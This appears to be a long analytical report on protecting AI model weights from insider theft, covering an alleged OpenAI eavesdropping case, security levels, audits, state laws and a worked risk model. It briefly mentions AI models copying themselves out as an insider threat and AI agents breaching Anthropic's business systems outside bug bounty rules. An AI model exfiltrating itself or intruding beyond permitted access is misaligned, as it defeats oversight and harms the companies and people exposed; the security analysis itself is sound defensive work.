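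OpenAI employees found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on September 30, 2026. On October 9, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer there since July 2025. The indictment charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, not with theft of trade secrets or espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked a judge to revoke Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond.

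OpenAI worked out that the recorder had been in place for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. But in November prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on Alfozan's computer, dating from throughout September. Many concerned what "may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). If the prosecutors are right, the recording went unnoticed for up to four weeks, and the two-day figure covers only the last device.

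OpenAI restricted who could use the conference room. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the criminal complaint alleges that cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he wasn't authorized to enter it. The room had no camera until OpenAI installed one after finding the recorder. That camera allegedly filmed Alfozan coming back to look behind the television. The company says its AI models helped it trace the device to an employee.

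The investigation was fast once it began, but it matters why the employees looked behind the television. If they were making a scheduled weekly search, OpenAI has a control that should find a recorder within a week, and in three and a half days on average. If somebody was adjusting a cable, the recorder was found by chance, and the next one might stay for months.

Alfozan also allegedly asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. An alarm triggered by such questions would mostly flag honest employees looking for a meeting room, even though the questions look suspicious in hindsight.

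The case is relevant to physical access and monitoring, but barely to the protection of model weights. OpenAI said in October it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. A microphone can't record weights, though it might pick up a conversation about where they are.

### North Korean workers under false identities

North Korea has placed its IT workers in remote jobs under other people's names, which has been an unplanned test of pre-employment checks. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies.

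In 2024, KnowBe4, a firm that sells security training, reported that it had hired someone who was using a stolen identity. It had interviewed the applicant four times by video and run background checks, which were clean because the identity belonged to a real American. Soon after the new employee's laptop arrived, it began loading malicious software. The security team detected this through monitoring and cut off the laptop the same day.

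The background check showed that the named person had a good record, but not that the applicant was that person. Asking new staff to collect their laptops in person and show identification would expose many impostors at little cost.

These impostors fooled more than 300 companies, but the sensitivity of the checks is unknown because nobody knows how many impostors other employers turned away. If 400 companies received such applications and 300 were fooled, the checks stopped a quarter of the attempts, but if 3,000 companies received them, the checks stopped 90%. These workers also differ from someone trying to steal model weights. Many want the wages, so they apply for ordinary remote jobs and try to keep them. A spy seeking model weights would need one of a small number of jobs, and might have to work in the office.

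### Warnings inside OpenAI

Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed the recorder, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Staff had taken these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

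One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's internal messages.

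OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that the company now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson described its recent actions as the security "program doing its job". One source said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure in August.

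People who talk to reporters about a company's security are more likely than their colleagues to think it is bad. But the complaint about the shared repository is specific, and OpenAI disputed how much the repository contained without denying that it existed. An outside security firm, Hacktron AI, gave the complaint some support when it said that in July three of its researchers had broken into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached internal systems, including the repository. This is better evidence than the complaints or OpenAI's reply because it comes from an actual attempt to break in.

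The two accounts could both be true, since a company can be careless with code and strict with weights. OpenAI's statement about the weights is its own assessment, which an auditor could check.

Catching one suspect is also weak evidence that the programme works, because a company will sometimes announce an arrest whether it catches nine spies in ten or only one.

### Why these cases give no rate

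The known delays vary so much that an average would mean little:

| Act | Legal status | Time before the employer noticed | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's main series of uploads | Theft convictions, under appeal | 19 months from the first upload | News of an investor pitch, then a search of the logs |
| Ding's upload of December 2, 2023 | Described in the indictment | At most 6 days | Google detected the activity |
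| Recorder at OpenAI | Charged; Alfozan pleaded not guilty | About 2 days | Employees found it |
| Recordings throughout September | Alleged by prosecutors | Up to 4 weeks | Discovery of the recorder, then a search of Alfozan's computer |

The same company took 19 months to notice one set of uploads by Ding and less than a week to notice another. If a developer published only the second figure, it would be accurate but would give a very misleading picture of the developer's monitoring.

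These cases prove that particular controls failed, but they don't show how often controls fail, because nobody has counted the attempts. Ding's trial would have looked the same whether Google had stopped 999 other employees from copying files or Ding was the only one who tried.

Undiscovered and unreported thefts are missing too. A theft leads to a criminal case only if the company notices it, tells the authorities and persuades prosecutors to act. If half of all cases pass each step, one in eight reaches court, so the two prosecutions could represent 16 incidents. They could also represent about four if 80% pass each step, or 250 if 20% do.

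Randy Watt, who runs a consulting firm that assesses security threats, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". That amounts to a detection rate of one in seven. His estimate may be right, but a single arrest cannot confirm it, and Watt has a commercial interest in it because his firm sells assessments to companies worried about undetected threats.

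### From stolen documents to stolen weights

Ding's theft differs from a theft of model weights. Some of the differences would make an estimate of the danger to weights based on cases like his too high, and others would make it too low.

Size makes weights harder to steal. If a page takes up 100 kilobytes, which is generous for text, Ding's 14,000 pages come to 1.4 gigabytes. A two-terabyte model is about 1,400 times as large, so copying it at Ding's pace would take about 1,400 years. A limit on the total amount of data each person can send out could therefore stop the theft of a large model while still allowing a theft like Ding's. A thief can also profit from taking only some of the documents, whereas a model with a large part missing will generally not run properly.

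Far fewer people can access weights than documents. Suppose that 160,000 people can open a company's documents, that one of them steals documents every four years, and that 500 people can read its weights. If those 500 were no more likely to steal than anyone else, the company could expect one weight theft every 1,280 years. But they are not a random sample of its staff, and a foreign intelligence service that wants the weights will focus on them. The rate per person could be hundreds of times higher, and there is no way to estimate it from the document cases.

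The likely thieves of model weights also have different motives from people who steal designs or know-how. Ding wanted to start a company, and chip designs save a founder years of engineering. An employee leaving for a rival can use know-how in the new job, but would find it hard to explain having a complete copy of another company's model. Weights are most useful to someone with plenty of computing power and little fear of a lawsuit, such as a foreign state, or to someone who wants to publish them. Cases involving ambitious engineers provide little evidence of how often people try to steal weights for those purposes, or how well they hide it.

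Studying document thefts as near misses can still help to protect model weights. For each theft, investigators can ask whether the same person could have reached the weights and whether the same route could have carried a file that large. They can then check their answers with a planted test that uses a dummy file the size of the weights.

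## What AI developers, standards and laws offer as evidence on weight security

The known document thefts reveal little about the risk to model weights, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what AI developers disclose about how they protect them. Researchers have written standards that developers can measure themselves against, and lawmakers have begun to require disclosure. The resulting evidence is mostly about whether controls exist rather than whether they would stop an employee from copying the weights.

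### Where insiders enter RAND's five levels

RAND defines its five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at companies with the most advanced models, and assigned protective measures and tests to each level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what to install | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access limits, basic staff training | Internal reviews |
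| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access | External reviews, drills for staff |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person | Attacks by an elite outside team, including insider scenarios |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Attempts to copy the weights out, occasional integrity tests of employees |
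| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone | A search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

RAND's levels first include insiders at level 3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2. A developer can therefore truthfully claim level 2 without claiming any protection against its own staff. Even a level 3 claim may not cover every insider, because the levels depend on the resources behind an attack. RAND's examples at level 3 include disgruntled employees, but an employee working for a foreign intelligence service belongs at level 4 or 5.

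RAND's overview of the levels gives no pass mark for the tests. As with CISA's questionnaire, a developer could do badly on them and still have done what was asked. RAND also describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so each company judges for itself whether it has reached a level.

Level 3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the list of 110 requirements on which some US defence contractors gave themselves very inaccurate scores. It also anticipates the highest level of the CMMC programme, but the Defense Department has stopped ordering new assessments at that level, so a developer would currently have to wait for the government to confirm that part of a level 3 claim.

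The number of independent security layers rises from two at level 3 to four at level 4 and eight at level 5. An auditor can easily count the layers, but showing that they are independent is much harder, since one senior administrator might get past several.

The experts disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable. Staged thefts could settle part of this argument, for example by testing whether a well-designed interface stops 500 authorised users from copying the weights as reliably as it stops 30.

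### The draft standard for level 5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to turn level 5 into detailed requirements. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. They imagine an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

The draft, dated March 2026, sorts every job into one of five tiers by how close it comes to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. People in the third tier must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work. In the fourth, the employer interviews the employee and referees, and the employee gives notice of travel. Custodians of the weights, in the fifth tier, accept restrictions that continue after they leave.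 Only custodians may enter the secure areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Employers would repeat the screening every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. Anyone who spied for two years would therefore come up for screening at least once, which the old five-year cycle for US clearance holders did not guarantee. The shorter interval helps much less against a quick theft. If a custodian changes sides and copies the weights within a month, the chance that a routine screening falls in that month is only one in 13, about 8%.

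Most of the draft concerns what to build or install, but it also requires developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that the chips reject unsigned software. The draft includes no comparable test for its personnel controls, and a separate document sets out how to vet and monitor people. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and an outside team could test that limit directly.

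Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their draft. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that the secure areas meet the standard, and the draft leaves open whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. It also leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for level 5, or whether the government has to help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

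Researchers could investigate the second question by taking 100 past cases in which a government investigation found a serious problem, and giving private investigators only the information an employer could lawfully obtain. If the private investigators found 90 of the problems, government help would add little for cases of that kind, but if they found 30, it could add a great deal. The experiment would provide no evidence about spies whom the government's investigators missed.

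### What developers say about their own staff

Anthropic has made the clearest public statement about which insiders it does not claim to stop. Its February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of AI Safety Level 3, one of the company's own grades of safeguards. Anthropic says stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues give people who collaborate with a state's intelligence service as an example of such insiders.

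This admission is a self-assessment, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness, so it is stronger evidence than a claim of strength would be. It does not show how well Anthropic would defend against the less sophisticated insiders who remain in scope.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for safeguards that withstand malicious people inside as well as outside the company. A developer can sincerely hold that goal and still fall well short of it. OpenAI's later statement that its shared code repository contains no model weights is more specific and easier to check. The passage that Delaney and colleagues cite from Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 concerns AI models that might undermine human control, not theft by staff.

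Outside audits of AI companies are still limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that such audits could provide, and places the best current practice at the lowest. At that level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months mainly on one AI system and take most of what the company tells them on trust. Such an audit could find dangerous abilities in a model, but it would not establish whether an engineer could steal a copy.

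### Estimates of how secure the developers are

Several groups have published views on how secure AI developers are, but these are expert opinions, not measurements. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about its mission, states that current best practice falls short of level 5. The Task Force also expects developers to automate AI research before they reach that level unless they change course. Some of its members work in developers' security departments and have seen the controls from inside, so its opinion is better informed, but the page doesn't report results for any company.

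Gekker, Steratore and colleagues estimate in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that AI developers could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private money. They think level 5 would take at least five years and need government support. This suggests they did not think developers in general had reached level 3. The level 5 estimate is also hard to reconcile with the SL5 Task Force's aim of making that level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

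Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND gave the independent reviewers that disclosure before they read the paper. Two of the 12 also helped write RAND's 2024 study, so the two publications should not count as fully independent.

### A break-in that nobody had ordered

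In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

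The two companies' accounts are compatible. Cathedral showed that one route into the business systems was open, which a single success is enough to prove, but it did not show a route to the weights. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against judging a whole company by the part they examined. Their example is a developer that secures its public product well but its internal systems badly. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a break-in at the payroll system that the weights are equally exposed.

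The break-in had one advantage as a test over the exercises at Y-12, because Anthropic had not ordered it and so had no part in planning it. But it shared a common weakness of such tests, which is that the tester chose whether to publicise it, and Cathedral gains customers from dramatic results. If Cathedral had tried ten companies and failed at nine, people might have heard only about the tenth. Anthropic also has a stake, since it benefits from a reassuring result.

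The agents started outside the company, so this was not a test of insiders, but it is still relevant to them. RAND points out that controls on insiders also hinder outsiders who have taken over an employee's account. Salary records and private messages could also help a foreign recruiter identify employees who are short of money or unhappy at work. To judge Anthropic's monitoring, it would be most useful to know whether its security team noticed the agents before Cathedral made contact, and how long that took.

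The public claims and findings about the three companies can be sorted by the kind of evidence behind them:

| Claim or finding | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders | Self-assessment |
| OpenAI wants safeguards that withstand malicious insiders | Self-assessment, of a goal only |
| OpenAI's shared code repository contains no weights | Self-assessment |
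| Google DeepMind plans safeguards against models that undermine control | Self-assessment, of a plan that does not concern staff |
| Google noticed one of Linwei Ding's uploads within six days and others after 19 months | Incident record |
| Hacktron AI's researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems | Closest to a planted test, but by outsiders |
| Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's business systems | Closest to a planted test, but by outsiders |
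| Cathedral's agents did not reach Anthropic's weights | Incident record, as the company interprets it |

No row contains an audit of insider controls or a staged theft by an employee.

### What the law makes developers show

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most explicit rule on insiders. Companies that sign it must protect against insider threats, which under the code include AI models that copy themselves out. They must also give the EU's AI Office a description of all their security measures and a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk. That description is a self-assessment, even though it goes to a regulator. The code binds only its signatories, although other developers still have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate models itself, according to The Next Web's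 *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), but evaluating a model doesn't test the staff and systems that guard it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from using models inside the company and how the company secures unreleased weights against transfer by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has nearly the same text. According to Delaney and colleagues, both laws make a company follow its own framework but set no minimum standard for it. A developer can therefore comply by following a weak framework.

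Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These reports could provide the incident records that evaluators lack. But California's definition covers unauthorised copying of weights only when it results in death or injury, so that rule might not require a developer to report a theft that caused neither.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Their value as evidence about insiders will depend on whether auditors read the company's description of its controls, sample records to see whether the controls operate, or test the controls by trying to get a dummy file past them.

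### Is a low number of flagged employees good news?

Because the laws leave the contents of a risk report largely open, Delaney and colleagues propose a template in which a developer reports on the means, motive and opportunity that insiders have to do harm. For opportunity, the developer would give the number of people at each level of access, describe its monitoring and report any tests with insider scenarios. For motive, it would summarise its background checks for high-risk jobs, list security violations whether or not anyone meant harm, and state how many employees it had flagged as a concern. This material would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a detailed account of the controls would also help a thief.

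The template is more demanding than the laws. Developers would have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, explain any evidence they left out, and update the report within 14 days if something undermined it, or otherwise every three months.

Delaney and colleagues treat a low number of flagged employees as reassuring when it comes with thorough vetting and strong deterrence. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how good the detection is. Suppose two developers each have ten employees whose conduct deserves investigation. The first flags eight and the second flags two. The second developer's report looks better only because its monitoring is worse. Rewarding low numbers would also give managers a reason to raise the threshold for flagging someone.

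To interpret the count, a regulator needs to know roughly what share of such conduct the monitoring catches. If planted tests suggest that the first developer catches 80% and the second 20%, dividing their counts of eight and two by those rates gives an estimate of ten for each. The template already recommends that developers who use an AI system to monitor other AI systems report what share of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms. The section on human insiders has no equivalent recommendation, though it does recommend penetration tests in which testers play insiders backed by a foreign state.

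Recorded violations have the same ambiguity, but they are common enough to estimate how many went undetected, using a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. Suppose that in one quarter, monitoring software finds 30 cases of employees copying confidential files to private accounts, and colleagues independently report 20 cases, ten of which the software also found. The software caught half of the cases that colleagues reported. If it caught half of all cases, there were about 60, so roughly 20 escaped both. Employees who hide their actions well are likely to evade both the software and their colleagues, which makes the estimate too low. Even so, a developer that reported how each violation was discovered would give a regulator much more information than one that reported only a total.

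### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, and to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The researchers call their own cost estimates loose.

| Level of assurance | Typical length | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
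| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence and basic security failures in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by the company | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

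They recommend the first level as a minimum for companies with advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In a January 2026 paper, they forecast that the second level would be feasible by mid-2026. They expected the third in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, with both dates very uncertain and dependent on heavy investment.

The second level is the first that would add much evidence about staff theft. Its auditors interview staff in several departments and compare what a company does with what its policies require. They could find, for example, that the list of people with access to the weights is six months out of date. Cost should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers, though the small defence contractors who complained about the price of audits had a much stronger case. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in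 annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and a cost of $1 million is at most 0.2% of that.

The higher levels are designed mainly to test whether a company is deceiving its auditors. But managers could give auditors every record they have and still not know that an employee has copied the weights. An honest company with poor monitoring would pass such a test, so an audit meant to cover insiders should also include staged thefts, with the auditors choosing the time and method.

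Audits add insider risk because auditors with deep access become insiders themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material on the company's premises and dividing it among auditors so that few see everything. They also propose an official body to oversee the auditors, and at the third level they would require someone other than the audited company to fund the audit. That would remove one incentive for leniency that defence contractors' assessors still have.

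### Whether to vet more widely

Ordinary commercial background checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment. Gekker and colleagues want to adapt the US government's clearance investigations for AI staff with sensitive access. Those investigations also cover finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. A milder version would borrow only some parts, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without granting a formal clearance. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not place them among the top ten priorities.

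The best argument for involving the government is that it can search intelligence records that employers cannot. But a clearance does not guarantee loyalty, as 147 of the 209 American spies on Herbig's list held one when they began spying. This does not show that clearances are useless, because people with clearances have the most secrets to sell and nobody knows how many spies the investigations turned away.

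Foreign staff pose the hardest problem. US clearances generally go only to citizens, but AI developers recruit worldwide. An investigator in California may be unable to verify someone's finances or past in another country. Thiergart and colleagues list equivalent screening for non-citizens and overseas offices as an open question. A hostile government can also threaten relatives who live under its control. Herbig's list includes only Americans, so it can't be used to tell whether foreign staff are more likely to spy.

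Even if they were, excluding them might prevent fewer thefts than limiting access for everyone. Suppose 500 people can reach the weights, 200 of them foreign nationals, and that each foreign national is three times as likely as a citizen to steal. Replacing all 200 with citizens would cut the expected number of thefts by 44%. Reducing the 500 to a cross-section of 50 would cut it by 90%, without singling anyone out by nationality. The threefold figure is invented, and a foreign service might concentrate on the 50 who remained. But the smaller group would still be expected to commit fewer thefts than the 500 citizens unless its members became much more likely to steal.

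Privacy law limits how closely employers can monitor their staff. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in California and Illinois, which have strict rules on personal and biometric data. Even where intrusive questions are legal, they can do harm. If staff believe they could lose their access for seeing a therapist, some will avoid treatment. The employer may then have more distressed people in sensitive jobs, with fewer willing to disclose their distress.

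Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that overly strict personnel security can slow research, make a company too dependent on a few cleared people and put off talented applicants. Developers could measure some of these effects during a trial by recording how long vetting takes, how many candidates withdraw and how often work stops because nobody with the right access is available. The security benefit is much harder to measure, because a trial with 500 employees would probably include no thieves.

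## A worked assessment of one developer's protection against staff theft

The fictional AI developer with 500 staff who can access its model weights still has to tell its board how large the risk is. It cannot get a useful figure from four years without a known theft. Instead, it can split the risk into parts and look for evidence on each one. Every input below is illustrative.

### Four numbers multiplied together

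The expected number of thefts a year is the product of:

- the number of people who can copy the weights alone, meaning without anyone else's help or approval (500);
- the yearly rate at which such people would attempt theft if nobody vetted them (1 in 5,000);
- the share of would-be thieves whom vetting misses (0.8);
- the share of attempts that the other controls fail to stop (0.3).

500 × 1/5,000 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.024

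That is one theft every 42 years on average, or an 11% chance of at least one in five years.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of model for cyberattacks. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. It estimates the chance of success at each step of an attack for attackers who have completed the previous step. The developer's 0.3 should likewise apply to thieves who have already got past vetting, who may be more careful than the average thief.

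The evidence for the four inputs varies greatly in strength:

| Input | Illustrative value | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can copy the weights alone | 500 | An audit of access, with attempts to get round the limits | Strong |
| Attempts per person per year | 1 in 5,000 | Past cases and expert judgement | Very weak |
| Share of would-be thieves whom vetting misses | 0.8 | Invented files slipped into the vetting workload, and histories of known offenders | Weak |
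| Share of attempts that other controls fail to stop | 0.3 | Planted tests | Moderate, for thefts like those staged |

If the security team stopped 14 of 20 staged thefts, the 95% interval for the share it fails to stop would run from 12% to 54%.

Even the order of magnitude of the attempt rate is uncertain. Herbig's list averages 2.6 new American spies a year from 1990 to 2015. If four million people held clearances, that would be about one new spy per 1.5 million clearance holders a year, some 300 times lower than the rate assumed here. The assumed rate could still be right, because the list leaves out undiscovered spies and foreign services may put far more effort into targeting each of the 500 people with access to model weights than the average clearance holder.

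### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Expected thefts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.024 |
| Vetting screens out nobody | 0.030 |
| Vetting screens out half of would-be thieves | 0.015 |
| Other controls fail to stop 15% of attempts | 0.012 |
| Only 25 people can copy the weights alone | 0.0012 |
| One person in 500 attempts theft each year | 0.24 |
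| One person in 50,000 attempts theft each year | 0.0024 |

Vetting that screens out half of all would-be thieves only halves the risk compared with vetting that screens out nobody. Even that would be remarkable, since most known insiders turned after they were hired. Cutting lone access from 500 people to 25 divides the risk by 20.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyberattack study, recommends using a Monte Carlo simulation to combine uncertain inputs. Many times over, a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range and multiplies the values. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the attempt rate is between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, that vetting misses 64% to 100% of would-be thieves, and that the other controls fail to stop 15% to 60% of attempts. If the inputs are independent and each is as likely to be too high as too low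 by a given factor, the 90% range for the result is 0.002 to 0.27 thefts a year.

About nine-tenths of that spread comes from the attempt rate, so better research on vetting would hardly narrow it. The average over the whole range is about 0.07, three times the central estimate of 0.024, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. A board that uses the central estimate would therefore plan for too few thefts.

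Comparisons between controls are more reliable than the estimate of total risk. Cutting the number of staff with lone access to 25 divides the risk by 20 whether the attempt rate is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000, provided the change doesn't alter that rate.

### Counting the people who can copy the weights alone

An auditor can confirm the cut in lone access within weeks. Confirming a fall in thefts would take about 130 organisation-years without a theft, even if every theft were detected. A record of that length would favour a rate of 0.0012 thefts a year over 0.024 by 20 to 1.

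The auditor should start with the accounts that have permission to read the weights, then look for indirect routes to them. An administrator may be able to grant permission to anyone, including himself. Backups may have looser access limits than the originals, and an engineer may be able to change the software that enforces the two-person rule. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers count access to the weights separately from access to run or fine-tune a model, and include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable.

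An overlooked indirect route can undo most of the benefit. If the official list has 25 names but another 100 people know the password to a shared maintenance account, 125 people still have lone access, and the risk has fallen by a factor of four instead of 20. The auditor should therefore also ask some of the 475 people who supposedly can no longer access the model alone to try to copy a dummy model.

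Most of the 475 staff can probably do their jobs without access to the model's files. They can run the model through an interface that doesn't expose the files, and ask a colleague to approve the rare task that needs more access.

### Four ways the estimate could mislead

A foreign recruiter who used to have 500 possible targets may now concentrate on 25. Suppose that half of the attempts come from people acting on their own and half from people recruited by a foreign service, and that the service recruits as many people from the 25 as it did from the 500. Attempts by people with lone access then fall from 0.1 to 0.0525 a year, and expected thefts from 0.024 to 0.0126. The twentyfold cut in the number of people with access only roughly halves the risk, though that is still worthwhile.

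A would-be thief among the 475 may also persuade or trick a colleague into approving the copy. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding, that adds 0.0011 thefts a year to the 0.0012 from the 25, so the risk falls by a factor of 10 instead of 20. If colleagues approve half of all improper requests because they don't read them, the risk only halves. The developer can measure this carelessness by having testers submit requests with poor excuses. It is much harder to test whether a colleague would knowingly join a theft.

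Controls may fail together, because a thief skilled enough to pass vetting may also know how to avoid monitoring. With these inputs the effect is small. If the other controls fail to stop 30% of all would-be thieves, the share who get past both vetting and those controls cannot exceed 30%, so the expected number of thefts cannot exceed 0.03. The error could be larger if the developer got the 0.3 by multiplying separate miss rates of 50% and 60%, since the same thieves may beat both controls. The true combined miss rate could then be 0.5, which would raise the expected number of thefts to 0.04. Staging complete thefts against all the controls at once avoids this mistake. If that is impossible, the *Methodology* suggests explicitly modelling the shared cause, such as the attacker's skill.

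Finally, the estimate leaves out routes that nobody thought of. The same paper sets their chance of success to zero for simplicity and acknowledges the gap. The lower the developer's estimate, the more this omission matters. If such routes allow one theft every 500 years, they add only 8% to an annual risk of 0.024, but they more than double a risk of 0.0012.

### An insider who responds to the defences

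So far the assessment has given the thief no choice of method. Adversarial risk analysis is a way of predicting what an attacker will do after seeing the defences. Game theory is also used for this, but it often assumes that each side knows the other's preferences, and an employer rarely knows an insider's. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender expresses its uncertainty about the insider's aims and beliefs as probabilities. A computer draws many possible insiders from those probabilities and works out each one's best move. The defender then uses the share of draws in which a move is best as the probability that the insider will choose it.

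Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, illustrate the method with an organisation choosing between anomaly detection, security measures with staff training, and random audits. The insider sees the choice and launches a small, medium or large attack. The organisation scores the possible outcomes, with higher scores being better. Its scores and forecasts for two of the options are:

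| | Anomaly detection | Security measures and training |
|---|---|---|
| Score after a small attack | −13 | −23.5 |
| Score after a medium attack | −0.25 | −7.5 |
| Score after a large attack | 11.5 | 8 |
| Chance of a large attack, by direct guess | 5% | 20% |
| Expected score, by direct guess | −9.9 | −7.6 |
| Chance of a large attack, after modelling the insider | 84% | 31% |
| Expected score, after modelling the insider | 8.8 | −10.65 |

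This organisation would prefer an insider to attempt a large attack, because large attacks are more likely to fail and easier to trace. Security measures and training rank highest when the organisation simply guesses what the insider will do, but anomaly detection ranks highest when the organisation models the insider's reasoning. Random audits rank last in both cases.

The example shows how much a forecast of the insider's behaviour can matter, but it is poor evidence for buying anomaly detection. All its inputs are invented, and some make the insider prefer a failed large attack to a successful one, which few thieves would. This happens because the insider mainly wants the organisation not to upgrade its defences, and expects an upgrade only if a large attack succeeds. On a scale from −100 to 100, a large attack is worth less than −50 to the insider if it succeeds and more than 65 if it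 fails. In a second version of the model, which includes the chance that colleagues block the attack, training comes out best by both methods. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a way of testing how far the answer depends on such inputs "has yet to be developed".

The AI developer can use the basic idea without the full method. Suppose there are three ways to copy the weights, and planted tests show that the controls miss 5% of attempts by the first, 5% by the second and 80% by the third, which uses an old backup server. These rates average to the 30% used in the original calculation. But an insider who knows about the server will use it. If every thief knows, the expected number of thefts rises from 0.024 to 0.064. If half of them know and the rest choose at random, it rises to 0.044. Closing off the server would make the remaining attempts less likely to succeed, and might also discourage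 some people from trying.

### Asking experts for the attempt rate

Since nobody has measured how often staff try to steal model weights, the developer has to ask people who know about espionage and corporate theft. The *Methodology* uses a procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and revise their answers, and the organisers combine the results.

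Murray and colleagues tried this with nine cybersecurity experts, who disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Experts would probably disagree in the same way about an attempt rate, since it depends on how many people try. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

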